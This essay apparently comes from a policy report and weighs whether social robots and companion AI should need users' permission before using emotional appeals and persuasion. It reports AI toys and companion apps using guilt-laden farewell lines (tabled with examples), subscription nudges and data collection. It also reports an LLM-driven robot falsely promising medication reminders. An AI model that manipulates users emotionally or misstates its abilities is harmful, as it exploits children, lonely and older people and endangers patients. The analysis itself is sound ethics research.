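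The toys also change quickly. Kumma discussed sex at length in PIRG's 2025 tests, and its maker suspended sales for a time. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), Kumma cut such conversations off when PIRG tested it again a year later. A plastic bunny from another company, Alilo, failed in both years, although the company had promised a review. Farewells may be just as easy to fix if a company wants to.

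### What a seller can do with a bond

A company has more reason to keep a child coming back to its robot if it sells a subscription than if it only sells the robot. Miko gives children "gems" for each day they play, which they can trade for stickers. After each exchange, its screen offers four things to do next. Murray and colleagues found that the fourth was sometimes a Disney or Barbie feature that requires a subscription, which costs $14.99 a month or $99 a year. A child who taps on the feature and can't use it will probably go to a parent.

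Common Sense Media found that some toys advertise constant companionship but limit free use to 30 hours a month. The group argues that this ties a child's attachment to her family's payments. Charging isn't exploitation in itself, since every conversation with a language model costs the company money, and a limit might protect a child from overuse. It becomes a problem when parents pay because they fear upsetting the child. A parent who would cancel a dull app may keep paying for something that her daughter calls her best friend. In Common Sense Media's poll, only 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion, and 56% explicitly did not.

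Murray and colleagues worry that children will confide in a toy without realising that a company is behind it. Miko's privacy policy allows it to keep, for up to three years, biometric data that could include information about a child's "emotional states". The company also says it may share some data with game developers and advertising partners, as The National (2025) reports. Curio, which makes Grok and Grem, says it deletes audio promptly and keeps transcripts for 90 days unless parents delete them sooner. Its spokesperson told Education Week (*‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, 2026) that its products have "parent permission and control at the center", though it is unclear how far parental permission resolves these concerns.

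A "dark pattern" is an interface that tricks or pressures people into doing something they didn't intend, such as a subscription page that hides the cancel button. In 2019 Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell argued that a home robot's cuteness can be a dark pattern too. They said it arouses the owner's feelings partly so that the company can collect data about those feelings, and that it draws attention to short-term pleasures and away from long-term decisions. Their argument goes too far if it condemns every cute robot. It fits better when the cute feature and the data collection are connected, as when a robot asks its owner what is making her sad and sends the answer to a company that advertises to her.

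A companion robot for an older person offers the same opportunities for manipulation. A week before a woman's subscription runs out, her robot could tell her that it would hate to lose their morning chats. If her daughter pays, the robot could say this to the mother and leave her to persuade her daughter to renew.

### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

The best evidence on whether appeals to stay work comes from text chatbots, which have no bodies. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to have one. An app can therefore often detect when someone is about to leave.

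The researchers then audited six companion apps. They had a language model play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, and repeated this 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers classified the replies to the goodbyes. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of these replies used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies. This shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. The researchers describe the 37% as a share of all 1,200 farewells, but it excludes Flourish. The figure is 31% when Flourish is included.

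In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes. They then had to say goodbye, and Jessie replied in one of six ways. After that, they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Example | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint of something to come | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
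| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people significantly longer than the ordinary goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement rose by "up to 14×", but that must refer to the number of messages, because people sent almost none after an ordinary goodbye. The time people stayed rose at most about sixfold, an increase of 82 seconds.

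Neediness, the tactic closest to a robot's claim that it will be sad, kept people for the shortest time. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any tactic. People stayed mainly because they were curious or, with the more forceful replies, because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back. The researchers had suspected a single short conversation would be too little to make anyone feel guilty.

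Many people also stayed out of politeness. In 250 conversations that continued after the farewell, the researchers found that about three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied courteously. One person told the bot, "You take care of yourself too". Nass and Moon's account of mindless manners would predict this behavior.

The experiment probably overstates how well the tactics keep people talking when they want to leave. Participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, and they may have had nowhere else to be. Some of the extra time was also just politeness, since a question calls for a reply and an ordinary goodbye doesn't.

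In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Needy lines raised the average rating from 46 to 70 out of 100, and lines that tried to restrain the user raised it to 74. When the app hinted at something to come, the average was 43. So customers might get rid of the clingiest lines on their own, but they would have little objection to the tactic that kept people longest.

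A robot would probably be more effective than Jessie. People cooperate more with a robot in the room than with one on a screen, and a robot can follow someone to the door. A home robot also has months to build a relationship in which appeals to guilt work. In Horstmann and colleagues' study, some people left a Nao robot on when it begged them not to turn it off, after only ten minutes with it.

But a company may lose a user for good when she closes its app, whereas someone who says goodnight to a robot will see it again at breakfast. The robot's maker therefore gains less from keeping her for another 82 seconds, unless it sells advertising or tracks minutes of use. A clingy robot would also irritate its owner every day, and she could return it. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked equally well after a 5-minute chat and a 15-minute one, but we can't infer from this how well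 it would work after a year. The toy tests show that robots already use such lines, but we would need a trial in people's homes to learn how well they work.

### Who is easier to steer?

There is little evidence that age itself makes adults more vulnerable to robots, although people are usually considered vulnerable because they are old, very young or disabled. In Saunderson and Nejat's jelly bean game, age did not significantly affect how far people moved toward a robot's guess, and the volunteers who followed a robot through smoke were mostly students.

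The retirement village study can't settle the matter because it had no younger group for comparison. It also included few people who were vulnerable in other ways. Thirteen participants were married or in a relationship and said they were not lonely. The researchers excluded two people with low scores on a cognitive test, a sensible precaution in a study that needs informed consent. The findings therefore come from older people in fairly good circumstances.

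Cognitive impairment may matter more. Van Maris and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Klamer and Allouch, in which people with mild cognitive impairments rated a robot higher on nearly all similar questions. The two studies used different robots and tasks, so the comparison is only weak evidence. Memory loss could also make people easier to persuade, because someone who forgets that the robot made the same plea yesterday can't get tired of it or notice a pattern.

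Age does matter for young children, because they are still learning what a machine is. Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children aged five and under, partly because children that young cannot reliably tell AI from real people. In an experiment by Vollmer and colleagues, children aged seven to nine went along with a group of robots, while adults did not.

Loneliness is the most plausible risk factor and among the least tested. Common Sense Media warns that isolated, anxious or depressed children are more likely to become dependent, but its testers were not such children, so this is a judgement rather than a finding. Van Maris and colleagues expect lonely older people to become attached more easily. In their study, the two highly attached people trusted the robot more than the five with low attachment did (3.75 against 2.75 out of 5), but with so few people we can't tell whether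 attachment led to trust. Lonely people may also benefit most, since De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI companions relieved loneliness. Loneliness also changes over time, so a woman of 60 may be much easier to steer in the month after her husband's funeral than she will be at 80.

Someone can also have a lot to lose without being easy to persuade. A blind man whose robot reads him his post may be no more gullible than anyone else, and he may not be fond of the robot. But if it keeps recommending an upgrade, he can't simply switch it off, because he has no other way to read his post. He may also be unable to check what it has left out of a letter. He would be much harder to exploit if a neighbour came round every week to read his post to him.

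## Should these behaviours be restricted by default?

The robot's maker decided, without asking the woman with the blood-pressure pill, that the robot may tell her it worries about her. If she dislikes such lines, she has to find a way to turn them off. Under a default restriction, the robot could not use them until she, or someone entitled to speak for her, had explicitly agreed.

Babel and colleagues propose a rule of this kind. They sort robots into levels by how human the robots claim to be, from plain machines to companions that say they love their owners, and they want the user or a guardian to consent at every level.

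### The argument for asking first

The case for a default restriction can be set out in five steps:

1. Robots' emotional appeals and persuasive guidance can change what people choose.
2. People often fail to notice this influence, or cannot easily resist it.
3. Those who deploy a robot may want something different from what its user wants.
4. If the robot steers the user wrongly, she bears most of the cost.
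5. So anyone who wants to influence her in these ways should have to get permission first.

Even if the first four statements are all true, a warning label might be enough. The conclusion also depends on a moral principle, roughly that someone who wants to take a risk with another person's judgement should ask her first if asking is easy. Medicine already follows this principle, but sales mostly doesn't. A car salesman is allowed to flatter a customer without her permission, though all four statements could be true of him. A defender of the restriction can answer that the customer knows what the salesman wants and can walk out of the showroom, whereas the woman's robot is in her kitchen every morning and she may well think it is on her side.

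### How far the experiments support it

There is good evidence that robots can change people's choices, at least small ones made soon after the robot speaks. Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*, had 135 people sit on a sofa and play a guessing game with Misty, a baby-faced desktop robot whose speech a hidden experimenter controlled. After about ten minutes, Misty announced a five-minute break and urged them to get up. It told half of them, "It would make me happy if you could stand up and walk around." It told the others that, according to research, active breaks improve health. People who heard the emotional appeal stayed active longer.

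Misty looked slightly concerned when it made the plea and neutral when it gave the facts, so its facial expression may explain part of the effect. The participants were also young, averaging about 25, and had little reason to refuse. Still, the experiment adds to the jelly bean result, and this time the robot asked for something people do for their health.

Robots can also make people more cautious. *Robots to the rescue* (2026) reports that young adults took fewer risks when a robot discouraged them, and that the robot's remarks had more effect on people who thought well of it. Encouragement made no significant difference, although students in the earlier balloon game took more risks when Pepper urged them to.

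Many of the measured effects are small. In the online study with the chatbot Charlie, people shifted on average by less than a tenth of the maximum possible. But small effects could add up, because a home robot can repeat its request every day and its maker may sell many robots. Suppose a guilt-inducing line gets one extra "yes" for every hundred times a robot uses it. An owner who hears it daily would give in three or four extra times a year and hardly notice. Across 100,000 such owners, that makes 365,000 extra times a year, which would be worth a good deal to the company if each "yes" were a purchase.

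This calculation assumes that the line keeps working over time, which few studies are long enough to test. Of the 38 laboratory and field studies in *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, 25 lasted a single session.

The evidence that people can't notice or resist a robot's influence is more mixed. Most people switched off the Nao robot that begged them not to, and Pepper was less persuasive when it was in charge. But people in the wrist exercise study exercised more for a friendly robot without rating it as more likeable or credible.

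In an earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues, people watched videos of a robot that used lines such as "I will like you more if you can be more physically active". They found these less appropriate than health facts, felt more reactance, and were less inclined to change their habits. Yet in the study with a robot in the room, the appeal to its happiness worked better than the facts. The video study measured intentions and the in-person study measured minutes of movement, so the results don't strictly conflict. They do suggest that people may disapprove of an appeal and still go along with it when a robot makes it in person. "Sometimes" would be safer than "often" in the second step of the argument.

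These experiments don't address whether companies' interests conflict with their users', which is a question about business. A conflict is easy to believe when toys advertise subscriptions to children, but a hospital whose robot reminds patients to do their exercises probably wants much the same thing as the patients.

The weakest step in the argument is about who is harmed. The woman is hurt if the robot pushes her into taking a pill that makes her dizzy and she falls, but she also has the stroke if the robot holds back and she stops taking the pill. A default restriction protects her from the first mistake and may expose her to the second, so we need to know how much good the restricted behaviours do.

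### What a restriction would cost

The most encouraging health result comes from *Social robots as treatment agents*, a 2020 pilot trial by Nicole Robinson and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 26 adults to start a programme immediately or four weeks later. In it, an autonomous robot helped them eat fewer high-calorie snacks, partly by teaching them to use mental imagery. By the fourth week, the immediate group had cut their snacking by about one standard deviation (d = −1.06), a large effect.

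*A social robot to deliver a psychotherapeutic treatment* reports that participants more than halved their high-calorie intake and lost an average of 4.4 kilograms. Twenty people completed the treatment, and these figures may leave out those who dropped out. Participants also kept their own snack diaries. The trial compared the robot with waiting for treatment, so a human coach or a good app might have done as well.

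Even so, a careless rule could prevent benefits like this one. A default restriction on persuasive guidance would cover a robot that coaches people to eat less. But everyone in the trial had volunteered for a programme to change their eating, so asking their permission would have added only one question to the paperwork.

According to *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, the robot had people set goals, recall past successes and imagine how things might turn out. It didn't need to plead, and the review does not list the trial among those in which robots showed empathy. Robots praised people in 20 of the review's 39 studies and gave them negative feedback in two, with remarks such as "Can you even make it?" One of those two studies suggests that rude encouragement can motivate people to exercise, so restricting harsh or guilt-inducing lines would give up some benefit.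 It would still leave most of what health robots currently do unchanged. Restricting praise as well would affect about half of these studies.

Carers of older adults seem to like emotional robots. Getson and Nejat (2024), in *Care Providers' Perspectives on the Design of Assistive Persuasive Behaviors*, showed 18 professional and informal carers short videos of a Pepper robot trying ten ways to interest older people in mental exercises. Most of the carers rated the robot's behaviours positively, and they gave the best ratings to praise with emotion and to emotion combined with an appeal to commitment. But they were judging how persuasive Pepper seemed, so the study doesn't show whether it would persuade anyone or whether the older people would want it to. Carers who look after several people also have good reasons to want a persuasive robot, some of which serve their own interests rather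 than those of the older people.

### Would asking first spoil the effect?

A line such as "I'll be upset if you skip it" may no longer persuade the woman once she has given the robot permission to say it. If so, a default restriction would permit emotional appeals only in a form that doesn't work. Babel and colleagues take this worry seriously. They want robots to be open about being machines in most uses, but they cite research that casts doubt on whether such a robot can be an effective tutor or companion. For an exercise coach that says "I believe in you!", they think some belief in the robot's agency might be essential.

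Allowing these behaviours might do less damage than this, since the jelly bean robot influenced people who knew, according to Saunderson, that it didn't have the feelings it described.

But the same evidence is also a problem for the view that disclosure is enough. In its strongest form, this view holds that adults may let themselves be moved by whatever they like, as long as nobody hides the facts from them. A notice is easy to give, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which appeals a user will welcome next month. Scheutz, who warned about one-sided bonds with robots, even suggested that the law should make robots continually remind people that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, doubt that this would stop people from becoming attached, and think it might spoil the comfort that some patients get from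 a robot pet. Berzuk and colleagues also point out that a robot's social behaviour can arouse real emotions, and a reminder may do little against these.

Critics of default restriction can't easily argue both that a notice protects people well enough and that asking permission would ruin the benefit. If people respond to a robot's claimed feelings even when they know the feelings aren't real, a notice protects them poorly, but asking permission won't ruin the benefit. If knowing this stops them from responding, a notice protects them well, but the benefit depended on their not knowing, which is a good reason to require permission. Which case applies may vary from person to person. Researchers could find out by giving two groups the same encouraging robot and asking only one group beforehand whether it may encourage them in this way.

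A notice would be more useful if it described the maker's motives. The woman already knows that her robot is a machine, but she may not know that its maker reports to investors how many pills its customers take.

### Keeping feelings out of machines

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, would go further than a default restriction. In *Chatbots shouldn't use emojis* (*Nature*, 2023), Véliz argued that chatbots should avoid emotive language and emojis altogether. The article is about text chatbots and followed a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter that it loved him and tried to convince him that he didn't love his wife.

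Véliz's case rests partly on how automatic our reactions are. People put more money in an honesty box for tea and coffee when a photograph of a pair of eyes is nearby, even though they know that a photograph can't see. Agreeing in advance to a robot's sad face may likewise not help a person much when the face appears. Véliz also mentions a 2021 study in which people consistently underestimated how susceptible they were to misinformation. Someone who underestimates a robot's influence in the same way will agree to it too readily.

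This is the best argument for a ban over a permission rule, but it is harder to apply to robots than to chatbots. Software can stop printing emojis, but a robot must have some appearance and way of moving, and these will always influence people to some degree. A rule against all influence would therefore forbid every robot. Babel and colleagues face the same difficulty when they ask for consent at every level, since their lowest level includes ordinary robot vacuums. A restriction makes more sense if it covers what designers add to sway people, such as a line about being sad, but not what people read into ordinary features such as a round plastic lid.

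Human carers also use guilt and praise, often effectively. Xu and colleagues cite research on close relationships in which lines such as "I'd be happier if you ate healthier" changed people's habits more than health information did. Robots may still warrant a stricter standard because, as Véliz argues, we can usually guess at other people's motives and call them to account if they lie to us. A partner who says this also has some happiness at stake and has to live with any resentment it causes.

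Borenstein and Arkin, in *Robotic Nudges*, add that permission between people doesn't automatically carry over to robots. Parents may offer a child a reward for behaving well, but we would not usually want a stranger to do so. They also note that a robot's owner can choose which behaviours it may use, while nobody has that much control over a human companion. The woman could switch off the robot's sighs, unlike her daughter's, if its maker gave her the setting, which makes it less reasonable to expect her to put up with them.

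Véliz recommends the rule for chatbots "that are supposed to be informative", which is a narrower and more convincing proposal than a ban on all emotional machines. A lonely man who wants a robot that sounds pleased to see him isn't asking it for information. Forbidding him one would be strong paternalism, which protects people from their own voluntary choices, as motorcycle helmet laws do. Borenstein and Arkin contrast this with weak paternalism, which intervenes only when a person would presumably have chosen differently if better informed or mentally competent.

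Critics also call a default restriction paternalistic, but it leaves users free to opt in. Until they do, it mainly limits what the company may do to them. The criticism has more force because people tend to stick with defaults. Borenstein and Arkin give the example of employees who miss out on free money from their employer because they never enrol in a retirement plan. Similarly, some people who would have benefited from an encouraging robot would never turn the encouragement on. But the same inertia would leave other people with guilt trips they dislike if those were on by default. The obvious remedy is for the robot to ask users to choose during setup and wait for an answer, so that fewer people end up with either setting by accident.

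### Judging by harm or by hidden motives

Sharkey and Sharkey argue that a robot deceives someone if it leads her to believe that it cares about her, even if nobody intended this, and that the deception is wrong if it is likely to harm people or society. They give the example of dolls in dementia care. The makers designed the dolls as toys, but some residents believe that theirs is a real baby and give up their own bed so that it can sleep well. Such a false belief may relieve distress, and the Sharkeys accept that robot pets such as Paro can improve vulnerable people's health and well-being.

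They also favour a kind of default restriction, in which manufacturers would have to show that a robot does no psychological harm, much as drug companies have to test their products. Sensitive uses, including those with young children and vulnerable older people, could stay prohibited until there was convincing evidence of benefit, even if the user agreed to them.

Requiring trials before approval has an advantage over relying on permission. A mother who agrees to a talking robot for her toddler can't know how five years with it will affect him, but a good trial might reveal some of the effects. The Sharkeys admit, however, that much of the harm they fear is speculative, because it would be unethical to run an experiment in which children had only robots for company. Regulators who demanded proof of long-term safety might never approve anything, but accepting a month's data could mean missing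 the most important harms.

A test based on harm also overlooks consent. Suppose the robot makes the woman feel guilty, she takes the pill, and it does her good. She may still object to how the robot persuaded her. Even if there is evidence that this kind of robot is safe for people like her, only she can say whether she wants it to influence her in this way. We ask for both safety and consent with medicines, where a regulator approves the drug and the patient then decides whether to take it.

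For John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, what matters most is what a robot hides. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes between three kinds of deception:

- *External state deception* misleads someone about the world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell a treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests that the robot has a capacity or feeling that it lacks.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals something that the robot really has, such as a camera that keeps recording while its eyes look away.

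Danaher argues that a robot usually isn't being deceptive when it shows a feeling. We can't observe other people's feelings directly, so we judge whether they care about us by how they behave. Danaher thinks that if a robot behaves consistently and completely enough as if it cares, we should treat its caring as genuine for ethical purposes. A robot that says it is fond of its owner but acts against her interests fails this test because its behaviour is inconsistent.

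On this view, hiding things is much worse, especially for a companion robot. The robot shares someone's days and seems to be her friend, which builds the kind of close relationship in which people owe each other loyalty, so secretly working for somebody else amounts to betrayal. Danaher suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote love letters in another man's name.

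When a robot says it is worried about a user's pill, it is useful to ask whether its words fit what it does. They fit if it also asks about the user's dizziness and suggests calling the doctor, but not if it expresses worry only in the week before the subscription runs out.

Relying on behaviour is risky because designers can copy it. A dog's whimper is decent evidence of pain partly because nobody designed it to sell anything. A company that wants its robot to seem caring will reproduce the signs that people look for, and the better it does this, the weaker those signs become as evidence that the robot cares. Even if Danaher is right about feelings, sincere ones can still put unfair pressure on someone, as the upset doctor's did. Danaher's argument therefore removes one reason for restricting emotional appeals, that they are lies, but strengthens another, since the closer someone feels to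 a robot, the more its maker can gain by using that closeness against them.

### Robots that nudge people to be better

The disputed influence discussed so far is meant to benefit either the user or the company. Borenstein and Arkin ask whether a robot might also nudge its owner to treat other people better. For example, it could smile when children share their toys and look disappointed when they don't. It could tap a father on the shoulder when his child has sat alone in front of the television for hours, or check a woman's diary and suggest that she spend a free evening helping adults learn to read.

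The best argument for such robots is that they would help people who had no say in the purchase, such as the child by the television. If only the owner can switch the nudging on, the fathers who most need it may be the least likely to agree to it. Borenstein and Arkin therefore consider three designs. With "opt in", the owner chooses the nudges. With "opt out", they are on until the owner changes the setting. With "no way out", the owner can't turn them off, much as drivers can't turn off the speed limiters in some cars.

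Borenstein and Arkin don't settle on a default. They recognise that nudging someone for other people's benefit goes beyond paternalism, which is at least meant to help the person it restricts. Someone must also decide whose ethics the robot should follow. Borenstein and Arkin use John Rawls's theory of justice as an illustration, but a manufacturer could instead have the robot promote the manufacturer's favourite charity. Speed limiters are easier to defend, because speeding can kill people and a limiter doesn't work by making the driver feel ashamed.

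Opting in is useful because people often want help keeping their own resolutions. A man who is trying to give up smoking may ask his robot to nag him whenever it detects smoke, and to ignore his complaints. The nagging would be intrusive if the manufacturer had imposed it, but because he asked for it, the robot is helping him do what he had decided to do.

### When the robot changes what people want

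All of these positions depend partly on what users want, which a robot can change. Franklin and Ashton describe how a robot can learn someone's preferences by inferring them from her choices or by asking her. Neither method gives an independent check on a robot that has been influencing her for months.

Suppose that in January the woman dislikes hearing that her daughter worries, but by December she has got used to it and gives the robot five stars. Software that learns from her ratings can raise them by adapting to her preferences or by changing them, and the ratings don't show which happened. Franklin and Ashton warn that a robot could also serve its objective by making people more predictable, because predictable wants are easier to satisfy.

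This is a problem for any rule that relies on permission, because the woman's agreement in December may be partly a result of the robot's influence. It is a bigger problem for a rule that lets the robot use emotional appeals until she objects, because her objection is the only safeguard, and by then the robot's influence may have made her less likely to object. Asking first at least records what she thought before the robot began to influence her.

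Her earlier opinion isn't always the better one, though. Someone who hated exercise in January may love it by December and be glad that the robot kept urging her to do it. A fairer test is whether she still approves after learning how the robot changed her mind and spending some time without its appeals. The robot could switch them off for a month, and then someone outside the company could ask her whether she wants them back.

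### Kind lies and emergencies

Most people think that a lie can be right if it protects someone. *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (Johansen, 2024) reports that a study of public attitudes found people would sometimes extend this view to robots. Danaher describes a similar argument by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who think that robots should be able to deceive us when this serves a greater good, including getting along with each other. If a friend asks what you thought of his bad poem, you might tell him that he must have put a lot of work into it, and a robot without such tact would be hard to live with.

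This kind of tact hardly needs a rule requiring permission, since it isn't meant to get the friend to do anything. The greater-good argument becomes dangerous when the decision belongs to the listener. For example, whoever wrote the line telling the woman that her pill is only a vitamin might also think it serves a greater good.

Emergencies are the strongest case for letting robots influence people without permission. In a 2018 essay for Technology and Society, Arkin suggested that a robot might deceive a panicking person during a rescue to calm them down and help them survive, though he did not argue that this would be ethical. A robot has no time to obtain consent in that situation. Doctors treat unconscious patients without asking, assuming they would want to live, and a rescue robot could make the same assumption.

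A robot may not need to claim feelings to guide people in an emergency. In a staged fire at Georgia Tech, most people followed a robot that only pointed the way. The danger there was that people would follow wrong directions, and a robot that claimed to be distressed would have made this worse. A sensible exception would let robots give urgent directions to anyone in danger, but keep the restriction on emotional claims unless nothing else was likely to work.

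Babel and colleagues describe two cases in which a robot might have to claim feelings. In one, a robot tries to prevent a suicide by saying "I will miss you if you die". If that kept someone alive until a person could take over, few would complain that the robot hadn't asked first. In the other, a robot tells the chemotherapy patient that it will be upset. Her life may depend on the treatment, but it normally lasts weeks or months, so there is plenty of time to ask her how she would like the robot to talk to her on bad days. Babel and colleagues would allow such claims only if the person had agreed beforehand, or as a stopgap until human help arrives.

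A manufacturer will be tempted to stretch any exception for emergencies, and a robot could treat every missed pill as life-threatening, though missing one blood-pressure tablet rarely is. In one of the medication studies in *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, a robot contacted a caregiver over Skype when it noticed missed doses. If the woman has agreed to that, her robot can do the same, and the caregiver can ask her about the dizziness.

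## Which behaviours should need permission?

If a rule covered every kind of influence, the woman's robot would need her permission to tell her that it is eight o'clock. The rule therefore needs to separate ordinary speech from the behaviour that people object to. Babel and colleagues suggest doing this by grading robots on what the robots claim about themselves. Their framework is a preliminary draft, which they presented at a workshop in April 2026.

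### Four levels

In this framework, a robot can make a claim without speaking. It claims human likeness if it has a humanlike face, voice or way of moving. It claims agency if it presents itself as having its own goals, for example by saying "I" and never mentioning that people programmed it. It claims selfhood if it presents itself as having feelings, desires or a lasting identity. Only what the designers put into the robot counts, so an owner doesn't raise her vacuum cleaner's level by naming it.

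| Level | What the robot claims | Sample line | When the framework would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | "Beep. Boop." | Machines that don't speak, such as vacuum cleaners and delivery robots |
| 1 | Human likeness, with open reminders that it is a machine | "I'm just a machine" | Most uses |
| 2 | Agency as well, with no such reminders | "I'll think about it" | Only for a strong reason, such as better learning or healthier habits |
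| 3 | Selfhood and feelings as well | "I love our chats" | Rare life-or-death cases, with a stated justification |

Babel and colleagues want Level 1 to be the standard for most robots, with consent at every level. They would reserve Level 3 for cases like the suicidal person and the chemotherapy patient.

Some ordinary products already make Level 3 claims, which the framework reserves for emergencies. Education Week reports that AI toys may tell children that they "love" them.

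### Four ways to mention a pill

Suppose the woman's robot says, "It's eight o'clock. You haven't taken the white pill yet." It has claimed no goals or feelings, but Babel and colleagues treat human speech as a claim to human likeness, so this reminder belongs at Level 1. A beep or a flashing light would be Level 0. Strictly, a Level 1 robot should also keep reminding her that it is a machine, which could get tiresome.

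Now the robot adds, "Your doctor prescribed it because high blood pressure can cause a stroke." The level stays the same because the robot has said nothing new about itself, but it has started trying to persuade her. She knows the reason is her doctor's, so she can ring the doctor and ask whether it still holds now that the pill makes her dizzy. If the robot said "I think you should take it" instead, it would move up to Level 2 and give her less information.

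Babel and colleagues give "I believe in you", said by an exercise coach, as an example of Level 2. The robot now presents itself as having an opinion of her. The line contains no information about the pill, so if it works, it's because she wants to live up to that opinion. It could arguably belong in Level 3, whose definition includes claiming beliefs, but most people would hear it as a figure of speech, so Level 2 seems about right.

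The robot reaches Level 3 when it says "I'll be very upset if you don't", because her refusal now appears to hurt somebody. She could say no to the other three lines and bear the consequences herself, but this one also makes her responsible for the robot's feelings. Babel and colleagues' life-or-death condition would normally rule this line out for her.

For these four lines, the levels rise roughly with the pressure on her, but it is easy to find other lines for which they don't.

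### What the levels miss

Suppose the robot says, "If you skip it, you could have a stroke and lie here until your daughter finds you." The warning may be true, and it is Level 1 because the robot claims nothing about itself, but repeating it every morning would be cruel. Comparing her with people who take their pills on time would also be Level 1. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* lists such comparisons among the strategies that may demoralise people when robots use them repeatedly.

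Relentless repetition can score just as low, because a robot that asks the same question nine times claims no more about itself than one that asks it once.

The four levels also leave out false statistics, because they cover only claims about the robot. Danaher calls a false claim such as "Half the people who skip this pill have a stroke within a year" external state deception. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study of robots' lies that treated this kind separately.

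Robots also make false claims about what they can do. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024), in *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*, tested a care app that connected a Pepper robot to ChatGPT. The app could not set reminders, but when testers asked the robot directly, in German, to remind them to take their medication, it agreed in all 154 completed attempts. In 36 freer conversations, it confirmed a medication reminder 28 times, and each of those times it also agreed to remind the tester to take two drugs that interact dangerously.

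A robot's reply of "Sure, I will remind you in two hours" is Level 2 at most, and would be Level 1 if the robot added that it was only a machine. But someone who believed the reply could miss her medicine altogether.

A higher level doesn't mean a line works better, either. The text chatbot Jessie's needy line is clearly Level 3, but it kept people in the chat for less time than the hint of something to come, which is Level 2 at most. De Freitas and colleagues also found companion apps that carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye, which an app can do without claiming anything.

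Disclaimers also create a loophole. Babel and colleagues say that a vacuum cleaner that announces "I love to vacuum!" could return to Level 1 by adding that it was joking and can't really love things. By the same reasoning, the woman's robot could say that it will be very upset, add "but remember, I'm only a robot", and count as transparent. Like other reminders that a robot is a machine, the disclaimer may do very little to reduce the pressure.

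The scale can also be too strict. Without its disclaimer, the cheerful vacuum cleaner is at Level 3, which is meant for life-or-death cases. The cleaning robot that joked about partying with people afterwards is also at Level 3, while the one that called itself "just a poor cleaner" to win sympathy is only at Level 2.

The levels are still worth keeping because an inspector can apply them to a robot's words and gestures without knowing why anyone chose that behaviour. They identify when a robot claims to have feelings, which is a large part of what people worry about, but a rule about permission needs other tests for the remaining concerns.

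### Five more things to check

The five tests below come from this report's own analysis, not from Babel and colleagues' framework, and nobody has tried them out as a set.

The first consideration is the stakes, which can count for or against allowing pressure. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated a robot that reminded an elderly resident to take medicine. They rated a painkiller as low impact, blood-pressure medication as medium and insulin as high, because missing insulin can be fatal. With insulin, every version of their robot alerted a care worker as soon as the resident acknowledged a reminder but didn't take the dose. That seems the right response, because high stakes are a much stronger reason to involve a person quickly than to let the robot plead.

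It also matters who benefits. Babel and colleagues assume that designers mean well, though they admit that not every company does. Encouraging the woman to take a walk serves her, but using the same warm voice to sell her a subscription serves the robot's maker, so her agreement to be encouraged shouldn't cover the sales pitch.

Settings should be stricter for more vulnerable users. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes using the same basic safety system for casual small talk and for training autistic adults at home. The home training had stricter rules, which prohibited emotionally intense language and abrupt changes of subject. The settings need reviewing from time to time because a user's vulnerability can change.

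What the robot does after a refusal may be the most useful test, because anyone can check it from a recording. Once she has said no, the robot could reasonably ask why or mention something she doesn't know. Saying the same thing again with more feeling is pressure. Ramanayake and Nallur built a cost for persistence into their simulation:

autonomy score of a follow-up reminder = −0.1 × number of follow-ups so far

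Reporting the resident to a care worker scored −0.7 for her autonomy, and the robot's nagging reached the same score by the seventh follow-up. The researchers chose these numbers themselves, and a real resident might lose patience by the third follow-up. Still, it is sensible to require a stronger reason for each repetition than for the last.

The remaining test is whether she can undo the result. An unwanted walk takes twenty minutes of her time, but a signed contract, a changed will or a belief may be very hard to reverse. Babel and colleagues worry about a "Santa Claus AI", a teaching robot that lets a child think of it as a person until an adult has to decide when and how to explain that it isn't.

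Applied together with the levels, these tests would sort the pill robot's behaviour roughly as follows.

| Behaviour | Starting position |
|---|---|
| A plain reminder, or a true reason that she can check | Allowed once she has agreed to have reminders |
| One repeat if she hasn't answered | Allowed |
| Praise, "I believe in you", or any other claimed feeling | Off until she permits it |
| Frightening detail, comparisons with other people, or her daughter's worries | Off until she permits it, even if true |
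| More pressure after she has said no | Off, unless she asked for it in advance and can cancel it |
| Any of these used to sell her something | Off, and a general yes doesn't cover it |
| False facts and abilities that the robot lacks | Never allowed |

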